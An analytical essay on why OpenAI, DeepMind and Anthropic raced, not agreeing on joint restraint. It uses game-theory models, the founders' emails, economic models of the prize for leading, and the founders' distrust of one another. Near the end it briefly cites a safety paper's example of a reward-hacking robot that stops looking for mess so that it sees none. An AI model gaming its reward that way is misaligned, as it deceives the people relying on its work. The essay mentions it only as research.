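The evidence about DeepMind's founders is less clear. *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*, a listener's notes on an interview, records that DeepMind began in 2010 as a 20-year project, which would put its goal at about 2030. But in Axios' *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI* (2024), Hassabis said he hadn't known it could be done in his lifetime. The 20 years look more like a plan than a confident forecast. Even so, a founder working towards 2030 can't easily treat AGI as a problem for the next generation.

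### Why urgency led to racing

At OpenAI, the people who felt the most urgency wanted to go faster. If low urgency were the main obstacle to an agreement, they should have been the keenest on one. Musk concluded from his estimate that OpenAI should redouble its search for the best people and achieve something significant within six to nine months. He added that overestimating competitors was far better than underestimating them.

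In a more detailed memo, Sutskever wrote that he wanted OpenAI to have the best AI results each year, to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and to grow from 55 staff to 200 by January 2020. He also wanted an "overwhelming hardware advantage". In the published text of these messages, neither man suggested asking DeepMind to take joint precautions.

Urgency can mean either of two beliefs, which move the trust threshold in opposite directions. The belief that joint racing is dangerous lowers P, the payoff when both labs race. If P falls from 4 to 2 in the two-lab game, the threshold drops from 0.67 to 0.50. The belief that a rival may soon win lowers S, the payoff from holding back alone. If S falls from 0 to −4, the threshold rises to 0.80. With both changes, it is 0.75, still above the original 0.67. Musk's estimate was about DeepMind's chance of success, so it mainly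 affected S.

Confidence in one's own safety work has a similar effect. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI believed it was uniquely on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. Someone who believes this will see more danger in a rival winning than in moving too fast themselves, so a shorter timeline gives them a reason to hurry.

Even OpenAI left some precautions for later. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term, partly because it helped with recruitment. The Charter's promise to assist a rival also applied only to a late stage of development. OpenAI's leaders could therefore see research as very urgent and restraint as much less so.

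The two labs lacked a present danger that both could see and neither could blame on the other's motives. Events in 2026 came closer to providing one. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), Hassabis called the power of Anthropic's Mythos model "probably a good warning shot".

### Why worried people seldom proposed slowing down

Outside the labs, too, people could be very worried about AI without favouring restraint. Katja Grace, who led the 2016 survey and helped run the 2022 one, described this in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022). In her experience, people who feared that AI would cause human extinction were happy to advise against actively speeding it up, but dismissed the idea of actively slowing it down. They would attempt the enormously ambitious project of designing a safe superintelligence, yet consider it unrealistic to ask people not to build a dangerous one. Grace warned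 that she was describing only her own part of a large community, and acknowledged that some people were planning for coordination later, such as when labs came to deploy dangerous systems.

The most common objection Grace reports is that careful developers would slow down and reckless ones would win. She replies that this depends on the assumption of an arms race, which fails if building the technology may kill everyone. In her example, a player loses one unit by building, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. If anyone builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that both players instead lose ten units in a disaster.

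| | Other player doesn't build | Other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| Player doesn't build | 0 | −10 |
| Player builds | −1 | −6 |

This is an assurance game with a trust threshold of 0.80, so a player needs a lot of confidence in its rival even when the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. The game becomes an ordinary arms race if that chance falls below 45 per cent and the other numbers stay the same.

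The median surveyed researcher's estimate, 5 per cent, is far below that level. But Grace stressed that her numbers were made up and that extinction would be much worse than losing ten units. At a risk of 5 per cent, the game is still an assurance game if a player counts the disaster as more than 17 times as bad as losing ten units to the rival. A company that thinks mainly about its market position might not weigh extinction so heavily, but someone who cares about everyone alive surely would. Two people who agree on the probability can therefore disagree about whether there is any point in restraint.

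Grace also built a model in which players divide their effort between safety and speed, and half of one player's safety work benefits the other. In one example, unaligned AGI (AGI that doesn't share its makers' goals) has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, and the rival puts everything into speed. The player still does best by putting everything into safety and giving up any chance of winning, because a safer win for the rival is better than an unsafe win of its own. That result depends heavily on how much of the safety work the rival would use.

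Her answers to the other objections vary in strength:

- To those who thought worldwide coordination hopeless, she replied that it need not take the form of a treaty. Shared information, stigma and similar local laws had already held back valuable technologies such as human cloning.
- Some people feared that calls for delay would betray friends at the AI companies. Grace thought that asking for caution was cooperative, since many of those researchers accepted the risk and none of them wanted to destroy the world.
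- If a delay bought only a year or two, she thought it could still be worth a lot, because safety research would continue and politics and public opinion can change quickly.
- She was less sure how to answer the claim that fast progress now might be safer, for example because safety research works better on more advanced systems. She thought this could go either way and knew of no decisive analysis.

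Grace's reply about coordination is a persuasive argument against giving up in advance, but a weaker guide to what labs could have done. Laws and stigma can restrain a company that wants to go ahead, whereas a voluntary agreement needs the company's consent. Grace guessed that convincing the ten most relevant lab leaders of the danger would produce a decent slowdown, but admitted she had little evidence. OpenAI's early emails are some evidence against her guess, because its founders already took the danger seriously and responded by trying to get ahead.

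### Researchers, parent companies and founders

Most ordinary researchers thought the danger could be dealt with later, so they had little reason to press their employers for an agreement. For the same reason, a lab that slowed down alone might have struggled to justify the decision to the people it wanted to hire.

Low perceived urgency may have mattered as much at the parent companies, though the evidence there is thinner. The *Book review* describes tension around 2017 between Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who was more focused on the near term. It also reports that Facebook offered more than Google for DeepMind, and that Hassabis refused because Mark Zuckerberg didn't seem to think AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Both stories come from a reviewer's summary of a book for which Hassabis was a major source, so they may be biased in his favor.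 But Google owned two of the three labs that existed before 2021. If Google's management saw no pressing danger, DeepMind would have had trouble committing to an agreement that required sacrifices, however worried its founders were.

Low urgency explains much less about the founders. OpenAI's founders, at least, thought AGI might be only years away, which made them want more hardware and better results than DeepMind. Low urgency may help explain why the founders put off some precautions and never settled on a dangerous step to restrain. But if they had simply believed AGI was even closer, they would probably have raced harder.

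## Whether leaders preferred joint caution to winning

OpenAI's founders expected advanced AI soon and responded by trying to get ahead. They may have been reluctant to race and willing to slow down if DeepMind did, or they may have preferred a lead to joint restraint. In the two-lab game, they preferred a lead if T, the payoff from racing against a cautious rival, was higher than R, the payoff from joint restraint.

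Whether leaders preferred joint caution to winning affects how much trust matters. If the labs faced the payoffs in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with T at 12 and R at 10, each would race whatever probability p it assigned to its rival's restraint. Distrust would then explain very little, because the labs would have raced without it.

In that case, only strong enough enforcement helps. Suppose an outside body fines any lab that races. A fine of two points or less changes nothing. A fine of three points lowers T to 9 and lowers P, the payoff when both labs race, from 4 to 1. The trust threshold then falls to 0.50. If the fine is above four points, restraint is better whatever the rival does, so neither lab needs to trust the other.

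### Why a leader might want to win

The obvious reasons to prefer winning are profit and prestige. The company that builds AGI first might earn enormous sums, and its founders would have a place in history. Both rewards raise T, the payoff for racing while others hold back. Penalties or a deal to share the proceeds could offset them.

A leader who cares only about safety can also prefer to win, if they believe their own lab is the safest winner. Suppose a leader puts the risk of disaster at 5 per cent if their lab finishes first after careful work and 10 per cent if it finishes first in a hurry, and puts the same risks at 30 and 40 per cent for the rival. Two labs that make the same choice are equally likely to finish first, and a lab that races against a cautious one finishes first nine times out of ten. The table gives the overall risk of disaster by this leader's estimates.

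| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab restrains | 17.5% | 36.5% |
| Lab races | 12% | 25% |

Racing gives the lower risk whatever the rival does. If the rival's leader holds the same beliefs with the labs reversed, both labs race, and each leader faces a risk of 25 per cent, whereas joint restraint would have lowered it to 17.5 per cent. The leaders are in a prisoner's dilemma even though both want only to prevent a disaster.

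The result comes from the leader's low opinion of the rival. If they thought the rival was as safe as their own lab, joint restraint would carry a risk of 5 per cent and racing alone 9.5 per cent, so they would hold back. With these numbers, they prefer to race once they put the risk from a careful rival above about 16 per cent, a little over three times their own. Evidence about the rival's safety work might therefore change their mind where an appeal to caution would not, because they already think they are being cautious.

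Another reason to race is the belief that someone will build AGI anyway. In the original game, R is 10 and T is 8. Suppose that when both labs hold back, an outsider might finish first and leave them both with nothing. If the chance of that is above one in five, R drops below 8. T is then the higher payoff, assuming a lab that races can stay ahead of the outsider. The remedy in this case is to bring the outsider into the agreement, or to show that it is too far behind to matter.

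These beliefs often go together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls asking himself whether to work on AI at all, given its risks. Part of his answer was that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, so how they build it matters enormously in a world with many capable developers. He was describing his thinking from about ten years earlier, and may have made it neater in hindsight.

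Even on this reasoning, a careful lab may not need to be first. Anthropic hopes to improve the industry by example, which it calls a race to the top. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to race, and that a lab can set an example from second place. If that is right, a safety-minded leader has less to gain from winning than they may think.

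### What the founders wrote in private

On 25 May 2015, more than six months before OpenAI's launch, Altman emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran, should begin a Manhattan Project for AI.

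Altman had expressed the belief that someone would build AGI anyway and that some winners would be better than others. A month later he described the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it to empower individuals, which seemed to him the safest version of the future.

The email is weaker evidence about restraint than it looks. Altman was dismissing the idea of stopping AI altogether, which is much harder than getting two or three labs to slow down for a year. He was also pitching a project to a wealthy man who already worried about Google. Still, after concluding that AI couldn't be stopped, he turned to who should be first without considering a slower pace. Google already owned DeepMind, and Altman's plan gave it a competitor, so restraint would now require caution from more than one lab.

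Altman did favour rules that would bind everyone. In the same email he promised that the project would comply with all regulation and "aggressively support" it. But in June he proposed holding back a public letter on regulation until the new lab was under way. He seems to have been willing to accept enforced limits, but not to delay the lab until they existed.

Brockman sounded more cooperative. In November 2015 he told Musk he hoped OpenAI would enter the field as "a neutral group", collaborate widely, and turn the conversation towards humanity winning rather than any one company winning. He added that this was the best way for OpenAI to become a leading research institution, so even his case for neutrality was partly a plan for OpenAI to get ahead.

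Profit explains little at this stage, because OpenAI was a non-profit and some of its first researchers probably gave up a lot of money to join. In February 2016, Brockman said that the founding team was paid $275,000 a year plus some Y Combinator stock, and that Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million. Prestige is harder to rule out as a motive. On launch day, Musk told the staff that OpenAI would "prevail" if it attracted the most talented people.

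Hassabis had a different idea of how to avoid a race. According to Mallaby's history of DeepMind, he hoped to get the best AI developers onto a single team, and he imagined elite scientists in a secluded research centre working only on creating superintelligence safely. A single project has no rivals, so it can take as long as it needs, and nobody has to check a competitor's promises.

The plan is good evidence that Hassabis valued caution, but much weaker evidence that he would have accepted restraint alongside an independent competitor. He had already turned down a higher offer from Facebook, so money was evidently not his main concern. Mallaby portrays him as wanting a pivotal role in the arrival of AI, like Ender Wiggin, the boy commander in the science-fiction novel *Ender's Game*. If DeepMind had led the single project, Hassabis would have had both joint caution and the lead. OpenAI's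 founding ended that hope, and no one is known to have asked him afterwards whether he would give up joint caution or the lead.

Brockman's reply to Musk on 21 July 2017, later published by OpenAI (2024), is the clearest statement of how OpenAI's founders saw the path ahead. Musk had forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and suggested it might be another reason to change course. Brockman set out three stages: a research non-profit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company for research and hardware from 2018, and finally a government project, which he dated only with question marks.

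A government project could have ended the commercial race, since a government can order companies to stop or take over their work. Brockman evidently did not expect OpenAI to compete in the market forever. But only the first two stages had dates, and because he was replying to a message about China, he may have been thinking of a national race in place of a commercial one. He did not mention an arrangement with DeepMind. Nine days earlier, Sutskever had written in his memo on hardware that with enough funding OpenAI had a real chance at "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". Someone who thinks the winner sets those conditions would see coming first as a way to make AGI safer.

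Many of the founders' emails became public through the court case between Musk and Altman, so OpenAI did not control the whole selection. OpenAI published some itself in response to Musk's legal claims, including Brockman's three stages and Sutskever's memo. But the dispute was about OpenAI's corporate structure, and a proposal for joint restraint would have made OpenAI look good, so it had no obvious reason to leave one out.

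### Outside money after 2019

By early 2017, OpenAI's leaders had realised they would need billions of dollars for computing power. In December 2018, Musk told them to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI announced its capped-profit company in March 2019 and a $1 billion investment from Microsoft that July.

Outside investment can raise T even if nobody's values change, because the lab then owes its investors a return. It can also lower S, the payoff from holding back alone. Sutskever had predicted in 2017 that OpenAI's need for funding would grow in step with its results. A lab in that position has to impress investors before it can afford its next system, so if it paused for a year it might lose its next funding round as well as its place in the race. The cap on investors' returns worked in the other direction, but only for winnings large enough to reach it.

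The timing counts against money as the main explanation. OpenAI was funded by donations from 2015 to 2018, and the labs made no agreement in those years. DeepMind had a commercial parent throughout, but OpenAI was free to propose an agreement. Investment probably made an agreement harder to reach after 2019, but it probably wasn't the reason none already existed.

Later evidence about investors' attitudes is mixed. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post written after Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, quotes a warning in the company's prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Anthropic's shares did rise about 7 per cent on the morning that news broke of a delay to its next model, but this is poor evidence that investors welcomed the delay, because the stock was also joining major share indexes that day,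 which forces some funds to buy.

### Support for a pause

Many expressions of support for cooperation, from the Asilomar principle to the Charter's promise to assist a rival, weigh against this evidence. Most of them cannot settle whether T was above R, because both labs prefer joint restraint to joint racing in the prisoner's dilemma as well as in the assurance game. A leader in either game can therefore sincerely support cooperation.

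An account by Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, is ambiguous in the same way. In March 2023 he organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause on developing systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no lab paused. That September he told The Guardian (2023) that many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause but were "trapped in this race to the bottom", so no company could pause alone.

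If Tegmark was right, those leaders ranked R above P, but he did not report that they ranked R above T. An executive who would have broken a pause as soon as the others began one could have told him the same thing. He also named nobody, and executives had reason to sound sympathetic when a prominent campaigner asked. In public they could be more guarded. *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023) reported Sundar Pichai's response in the month the letter appeared.

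In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies wrote that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A lab that expects its rivals to race faces this pressure whether its leaders prefer joint caution or winning.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, addresses the question much more directly. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark expected that if reliable systems for verifying a slowdown existed, Anthropic would "slow down or temporarily pause", provided that its leading rivals verifiably did the same. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, Felstead (2026) pointed out that a market leader was saying it was prepared to halt its most lucrative products on that condition.

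If every rival's restraint is verified, p is 1, and a lab then holds back only if R is greater than T. Taken literally, Anthropic's claim therefore meant that it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. Talk of a pause also carried some commercial risk, because Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that Fortune (2026) put at almost $1 trillion.

There are good reasons not to take the statement quite literally. An expectation is weaker than a promise, and the verification systems did not exist, so Anthropic gave up nothing by making the statement. Tech Trenches calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that one of the rivals will never slow down. A company near the front might also welcome a freeze that preserved its position. Favaro and Clark themselves described the incentive to defect quietly as enormous, because a lab that continued while the others paused could take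 the lead.

The statement also describes leaders' preferences in 2026, when AI systems were far more capable and their danger was more visible. Visible danger makes a hurried win less attractive, since it may end in disaster. The same leaders could have preferred winning to joint caution five years earlier.

By the end of 2026 several leaders were asking for limits in law. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. In November Amodei argued that only a legal mandate could make every company comply (*AI leaders beg*, Ya Libnan, 2026, reprinted from Axios). Leaders in a prisoner's dilemma should want enforcement, but so should leaders in an assurance game who distrust even one rival. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, saw a commercial motive in Amodei's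 plan. He called it "regulatory capture" because large labs could absorb compliance costs that start-ups could not.

### How far words reveal preferences

The best evidence of what the leaders preferred would have been whether they accepted or refused an offer of joint restraint, but as far as the public record shows, no lab offered another a specific, checkable agreement before 2023. The fact that the labs raced does not settle the question, because a lab that prefers joint restraint to any other outcome will still race if it does not trust the others enough.

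Public support for cooperation is weak evidence that a leader prefers joint restraint to winning. Suppose an observer initially thinks the leader is equally likely to prefer either. Suppose also that 95 per cent of leaders who prefer restraint would publicly endorse cooperation, and that 80 per cent of those who prefer winning would too, because an endorsement requires no sacrifice and helps with recruitment. An endorsement then raises the probability that the leader prefers restraint from 50 to only 54 per cent. If 90 per cent of leaders who prefer restraint and 20 per cent of the others would accept a binding offer, acceptance would raise it from 50 to 82 per cent. These percentages are invented, but any plausible ones would show a similar contrast.

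The absence of known offers is some evidence, though not strong, that leaders preferred winning. Asking is easy, so a leader who wanted joint restraint above all had a reason to try. But leaders might have seen no point in asking for promises that nobody could check, or lawyers might have advised against it. A private offer could also have left no record.

A lab's sacrifices are better evidence of its preferences than its statements. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he called this a very substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Outsiders had only Anthropic's word for the original date, but the company had already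 disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Part of the purpose was to protect the model from theft, which also served Anthropic's commercial interests. The nearest equivalent before 2023 is Anthropic's decision to hold back the first version of Claude, which also had possible commercial explanations.

That leaves the founders' emails as the best evidence for the early years, because they were not written for the public. They suggest that Altman and Sutskever wanted OpenAI to be first largely because they thought AGI was coming anyway and that the first lab to build it would shape what followed. Those beliefs are enough to make someone prefer winning to joint caution (T above R), even without greed. The evidence on Hassabis is more mixed, since he wanted both caution and a central role.

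### A model of the prize for leading

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) uses an economic model to estimate how much of a race could come from the reward for leading. The model separates that reward from another cause of haste, which is that each lab bears only part of the danger it creates.

In the model, several identical labs start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and work towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab. If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps a business of some value, and one also wins a commercial prize. Finishing earlier makes a lab more likely to win the prize. With Gan's numbers, a lab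 a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning, compared with one in three if all are level.

A lab will accept another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger by enough. Under a common rule that sets one pace for all the labs, the required reduction is r, the monthly cost of waiting, which Gan sets at 0.25 per cent. For N competing labs it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term is N times r because each lab counts only one Nth of the danger that its own speed adds. The second term is the pull of the prize. For three labs, with κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the terms come to 0.75 and 7.5 per cent. A competing lab therefore demands about 33 times as much safety for each month of delay as a common rule would.

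| | Computing power spent on capabilities | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs compete, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If speed no longer affects the prize, the gap in the probability of catastrophe between racing and a common rule shrinks by 63 of its 69 percentage points, or 91 per cent. The share is smaller if Gan first makes each lab count all the danger from its own research. That change cuts the probability from 75 to 33 per cent, and the prize then accounts for only 39 per cent of the original gap. The average of the two orders is 65 per cent. The two causes strengthen each other, because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates will take larger risks for the same prize.

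The prize matters less if the race is less dangerous. When Gan lowers the probability of catastrophe at full speed to 25 per cent, the average falls from 65 to 44 per cent. If that probability is below about 12 per cent, the labs would race faster than Gan assumes even without a prize for speed. In this model, leaders who thought the danger small could race without any special wish to win, and only those who thought it serious must have seen a large reward in coming first.

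Gan assumed, rather than found, that labs devote half their computing power to capabilities, and then chose κ so that three racing labs would behave that way. The prize therefore accounts for whatever the other causes do not explain. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not estimates for real labs. The model also keeps each lab's research share constant, fixes safety work at 5 per cent of computing power, and leaves out income from customers and any harm to people outside the industry.

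Within those limits, a voluntary promise to keep to the slow pace would fail, because each lab would gain by speeding up while the others kept the promise (T exceeds R). If one lab slows down anyway, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the industry gets 27 per cent of the safety benefit of a common rule. Labs hurry more when they have more competitors. Each lab would devote 11 per cent of its computing power to capabilities if there were two labs, and 95 per cent, the most the model allows, if there were four. In a variant where each new lab adds danger, research shares can fall as labs join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

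Gan also considers labs that publish every capability finding immediately, so that none can get ahead and all slow to the pace set by the common rule. OpenAI began by sharing its research, but in January 2016 Sutskever already expected it to share less as AGI came closer. The labs would have become more secretive just as a lead became most valuable.

The labs in the model are identical, so none can believe it would be the safest winner, and they compete only for commercial gain. A leader who believes a rival's victory would be more dangerous has another reason to win, which Gan's figures leave out. That reason probably mattered more than money to OpenAI's founders in 2015.

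## Distrust between labs founded to correct one another

OpenAI's founders did not want Google to build AGI first, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build AI in their own way. A lab founded to correct another doubts from the start that the other lab is cautious enough and expects great harm if that lab wins, and both beliefs make restraint harder to choose.

In the two-lab game, a lab that thinks its rival has a 50 per cent chance of holding back should race, since racing has an expected payoff of 6 and restraint only 5. If the lab also thinks a reckless rival's victory would be a disaster, its payoff from holding back alone (S) might fall from 0 to −10, which would raise the trust threshold from 0.67 to 0.875. The same belief also lowers the payoff when both race (P), because the rival could win that race too. If P falls from 4 to −1, the threshold falls slightly, to 0.82.

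In these figures, the rival is dangerous only when it hurries. But the founders might fear what the rival would do with AGI even if it worked carefully. Suppose a rival's victory lowers the lab's payoff by ten points. The rival always wins if the lab holds back alone, never wins if the lab races alone, and wins half the time if both do the same. Subtracting the expected loss from the base payoffs gives a different game.

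| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab restrains | 5 | −10 |
| Lab races | 8 | −1 |

When a lab distrusts its rival, racing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does, so the lab is in a prisoner's dilemma. Promising more safety tests would not help, because a rival that passed every test could still win the race. An agreement would have to settle who controls AGI as well as how carefully the labs build it.

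### The meeting at SpaceX

Musk wanted a say over AGI before OpenAI existed. According to the *Book review* of Mallaby's history, he tried to buy DeepMind early in 2014, supposedly to safeguard it for humanity, and was still bitter about the failed bid a year later.

Musk also distrusted Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. At the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk testified that a conversation with Page had inspired him to start the lab. By his account, Page shrugged at the idea of AI wiping out humanity (Digitpatrox, *Google’s AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk’s head*). He also testified that Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone biased towards his own species (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). This is only Musk's version, and he gave it more than ten years later.

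In August 2015 DeepMind's safety board met at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk attended, along with Google's leaders and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. The participants had a rare chance to settle how to develop AGI safely before there were two rival labs, but they reached no agreement.

Musk and Altman announced OpenAI that December, with Hoffman among the backers. Hassabis took it as a betrayal. In Mallaby's account, DeepMind had invited Musk and Hoffman in good faith, and they used what they heard of its plans to "double-cross" Hassabis. The launch also ended his hope of putting the best developers on a single team.

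The founders' emails support only part of this complaint. On 24 June 2015 Altman sent Musk a plan for a lab that would create the first general AI, and Musk answered "Agree on all". Musk had backed a competitor about two months before he met with DeepMind's safety board. Unless Musk told the others, Hassabis had good reason to feel deceived. But the dates also show that Musk and Altman had the idea for OpenAI before the meeting, so the meeting and its failure may at most have hardened their resolve.

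### Hiring from Google

A new lab needed experienced researchers, and in 2015 many of the best worked for Google. OpenAI could hardly become a counterweight to Google without hiring away some of its researchers.

The most important recruit was Sutskever. In pre-trial testimony quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, Musk said that Page, Sergey Brin (Google's other co-founder) and Hassabis did everything they could to keep him. When Sutskever chose OpenAI, Page stopped speaking to Musk, and they were still not speaking ten years later. Musk, OpenAI's co-chair, lost his personal contact with the head of Google just as the two organisations became rivals.

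On the day of OpenAI's launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI "to try to kill it". He added that DeepMind's people were "literally cornering people" at the NIPS conference, and he suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. According to a later email from Brockman, OpenAI raised salaries by $100,000 the day after the launch and asked each founding team member to promise personally to ignore all counteroffers.

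Altman thought DeepMind was preparing to "go to war", though he was passing on a rumour and counteroffers are common. He also reported staff saying that DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. Musk told the new team that they were badly outgunned but had right on their side. This was probably good for morale, but OpenAI's staff also learned on their first day to see DeepMind as an opponent in the wrong.

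### One mind to rule the world

Musk feared both DeepMind's strength and its aims. In November 2015 he suggested calling the new lab "Freemind" to contrast it with DeepMind, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. In February 2016 he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Brockman testified at the trial that Musk was "fixated" on Hassabis. The first thing Brockman remembered Musk asking at an early dinner about AI was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?"

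The argument was partly about what safety requires. A single project appealed to Hassabis because it would have no rivals, and Musk objected for the same reason, since it would have no counterweight. In March 2016, in draft answers for a *Wired* fact-checker, Brockman gave OpenAI's opposing view that many agents with similar capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check.

More information about DeepMind's precautions would not have settled this disagreement, because a group that fears concentrated power will not feel much safer on learning that the most powerful lab is very careful. For Musk at least, the game in the table at the start of this section may be a better model than an assurance game.

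Brockman and Sutskever shared Musk's fear that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis would control AGI, but they feared the same of Musk. In September 2017 they wrote to him: "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we." They mainly objected that Musk's proposed terms for a for-profit OpenAI could let him become a dictator himself. He had said he didn't want to control the final AGI, but the negotiations had convinced them that absolute control was extremely important to him.

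In the same letter they told Altman that they had been unable to fully trust his judgment, partly because they didn't understand why he wanted to be chief executive. Two days later Shivon Zilis, who advised OpenAI and worked with Musk, reported that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever.

Distrust existed within labs as well as between them. Four men who shared a mission and talked often could not agree on who should control AGI. An agreement with DeepMind on this would have been even harder. The quarrel also suggests that Hassabis's character was only part of the problem, since OpenAI's founders would probably have feared anyone in his position.

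### How distrust affected communication

Hassabis raised a safety concern with OpenAI. On 2 January 2016 he wrote to Musk, warning that open-sourcing AI would not "magically solve the safety problem". He thought OpenAI's approach might increase the risk to the world, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

Musk forwarded Hassabis's message to his OpenAI co-founders. Within an hour, Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open later, and Musk answered "Yup". Both had privately conceded much of Hassabis's point. The published emails contain no reply to Hassabis, although Musk may have phoned him.

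Some months later, Brockman told Musk that Google's policy staff wanted to talk. They feared that OpenAI would "build a public narrative that it's wrong to have any closed-source AI", as Digitpatrox recounts. OpenAI's founders did not believe that, and had told one another so in January. Telling Google the same might have removed this worry with little effort. It might also have created a new one, because a more secretive OpenAI would have been harder to watch.

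Suspicion also affected how OpenAI saw cooperative moves. In January 2018 Brockman suggested the head of the Partnership on AI, the industry-backed forum, as a possible OpenAI board member. He added that Hassabis had originally created the partnership "to steal OpenAI's thunder". Brockman may have been right about the motive. But if a rival sees even a joint forum as a competitive trick, the first mover's advantage in the sequential game shrinks. The same happens in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model when a player mistakes a peaceful act for an aggressive one.

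The closest thing to a proposal for restraint in these documents applied only to one lab, DeepMind. On 16 February 2018 Zilis wrote to Musk that there was "a very low probability of a good future if someone doesn't slow Demis down". In the exchange quoted by PC Gamer, she called slowing him "the only non-negotiable net good action" she could see and urged Musk to use his influence. Musk suggested a phone call and doubted he could meaningfully slow Hassabis.

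Zilis did not suggest that OpenAI slow down in return. She apparently thought DeepMind's speed was dangerous but did not treat OpenAI's speed as part of the same danger. Some of her evidence was weak, including rumours that people close to Hassabis met in a London coffee shop without their phones because they didn't trust him. It is hard to know how much of OpenAI's low opinion of DeepMind came from such gossip.

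### Anthropic's departure from OpenAI

Anthropic's founders knew much more about OpenAI, the lab they were leaving, than Musk had known about DeepMind, which he judged from outside, though he had heard some of its plans. They had seen OpenAI make decisions every day, and Dario Amodei had spent nearly five years there.

The split was polite in public. When OpenAI announced Dario Amodei's departure in December 2020, it said that he and several colleagues planned a project that would focus less on products and more on research. Altman wished them well and said he looked forward to working with them for years to come.

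Amodei later gave a fuller explanation, telling *Fortune* in 2023 that a group within OpenAI had come to believe strongly that models would keep improving with more computing power and that they would need alignment or safety as well as scale. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he denied that the group had left over the Microsoft deal or because it opposed commercial products, noting that he had helped commercialise GPT-3 himself. He said he left because it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and try your own.

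In 2025 he was blunter about trust, telling the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that a company's leaders have to be trustworthy and sincere, and that working for people who aren't means contributing to something bad. By then the two companies were fierce competitors, so he had a reason to describe the split in moral terms. The friendly announcement of 2020 was no more neutral, because both sides had an interest in avoiding a public quarrel. In all his explanations, the group wanted to decide for itself how to build AI safely.

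Employees who leave a lab to found a rival are likely to be those who trusted its leaders least, so the new lab starts with a lower opinion of the old one than the average employee had. Their departure can also make the old lab less trustworthy. OpenAI lost at least eleven people, including senior staff who worked on safety. If those people had been arguing for caution, OpenAI may have become less cautious without them, and Anthropic's founding would then have helped make its lower opinion of OpenAI correct.

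Anthropic's reasons nevertheless left more room for agreement than Musk's fear of a dictatorship did. Labs can negotiate over how much safety work to do by setting a budget or a list of tests. Anthropic's founders also knew whom to ask at OpenAI. There is no public evidence that either lab asked the other for joint limits in 2021 or 2022.

### Safety papers by rival labs

Distrust between founders did not stop their researchers from working together. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a June 2016 paper by researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, listed practical ways a machine learning system could go wrong, using a cleaning robot as the main example. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess might stop looking. Two of the paper's authors, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, later co-founded Anthropic.

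A year later, Amodei, then at OpenAI, and Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, were among the researchers from the two labs who published a method for teaching a system from human preferences. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one, and the system gradually learns what the person wants from many such choices. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a goal that is hard to write down as a formula.

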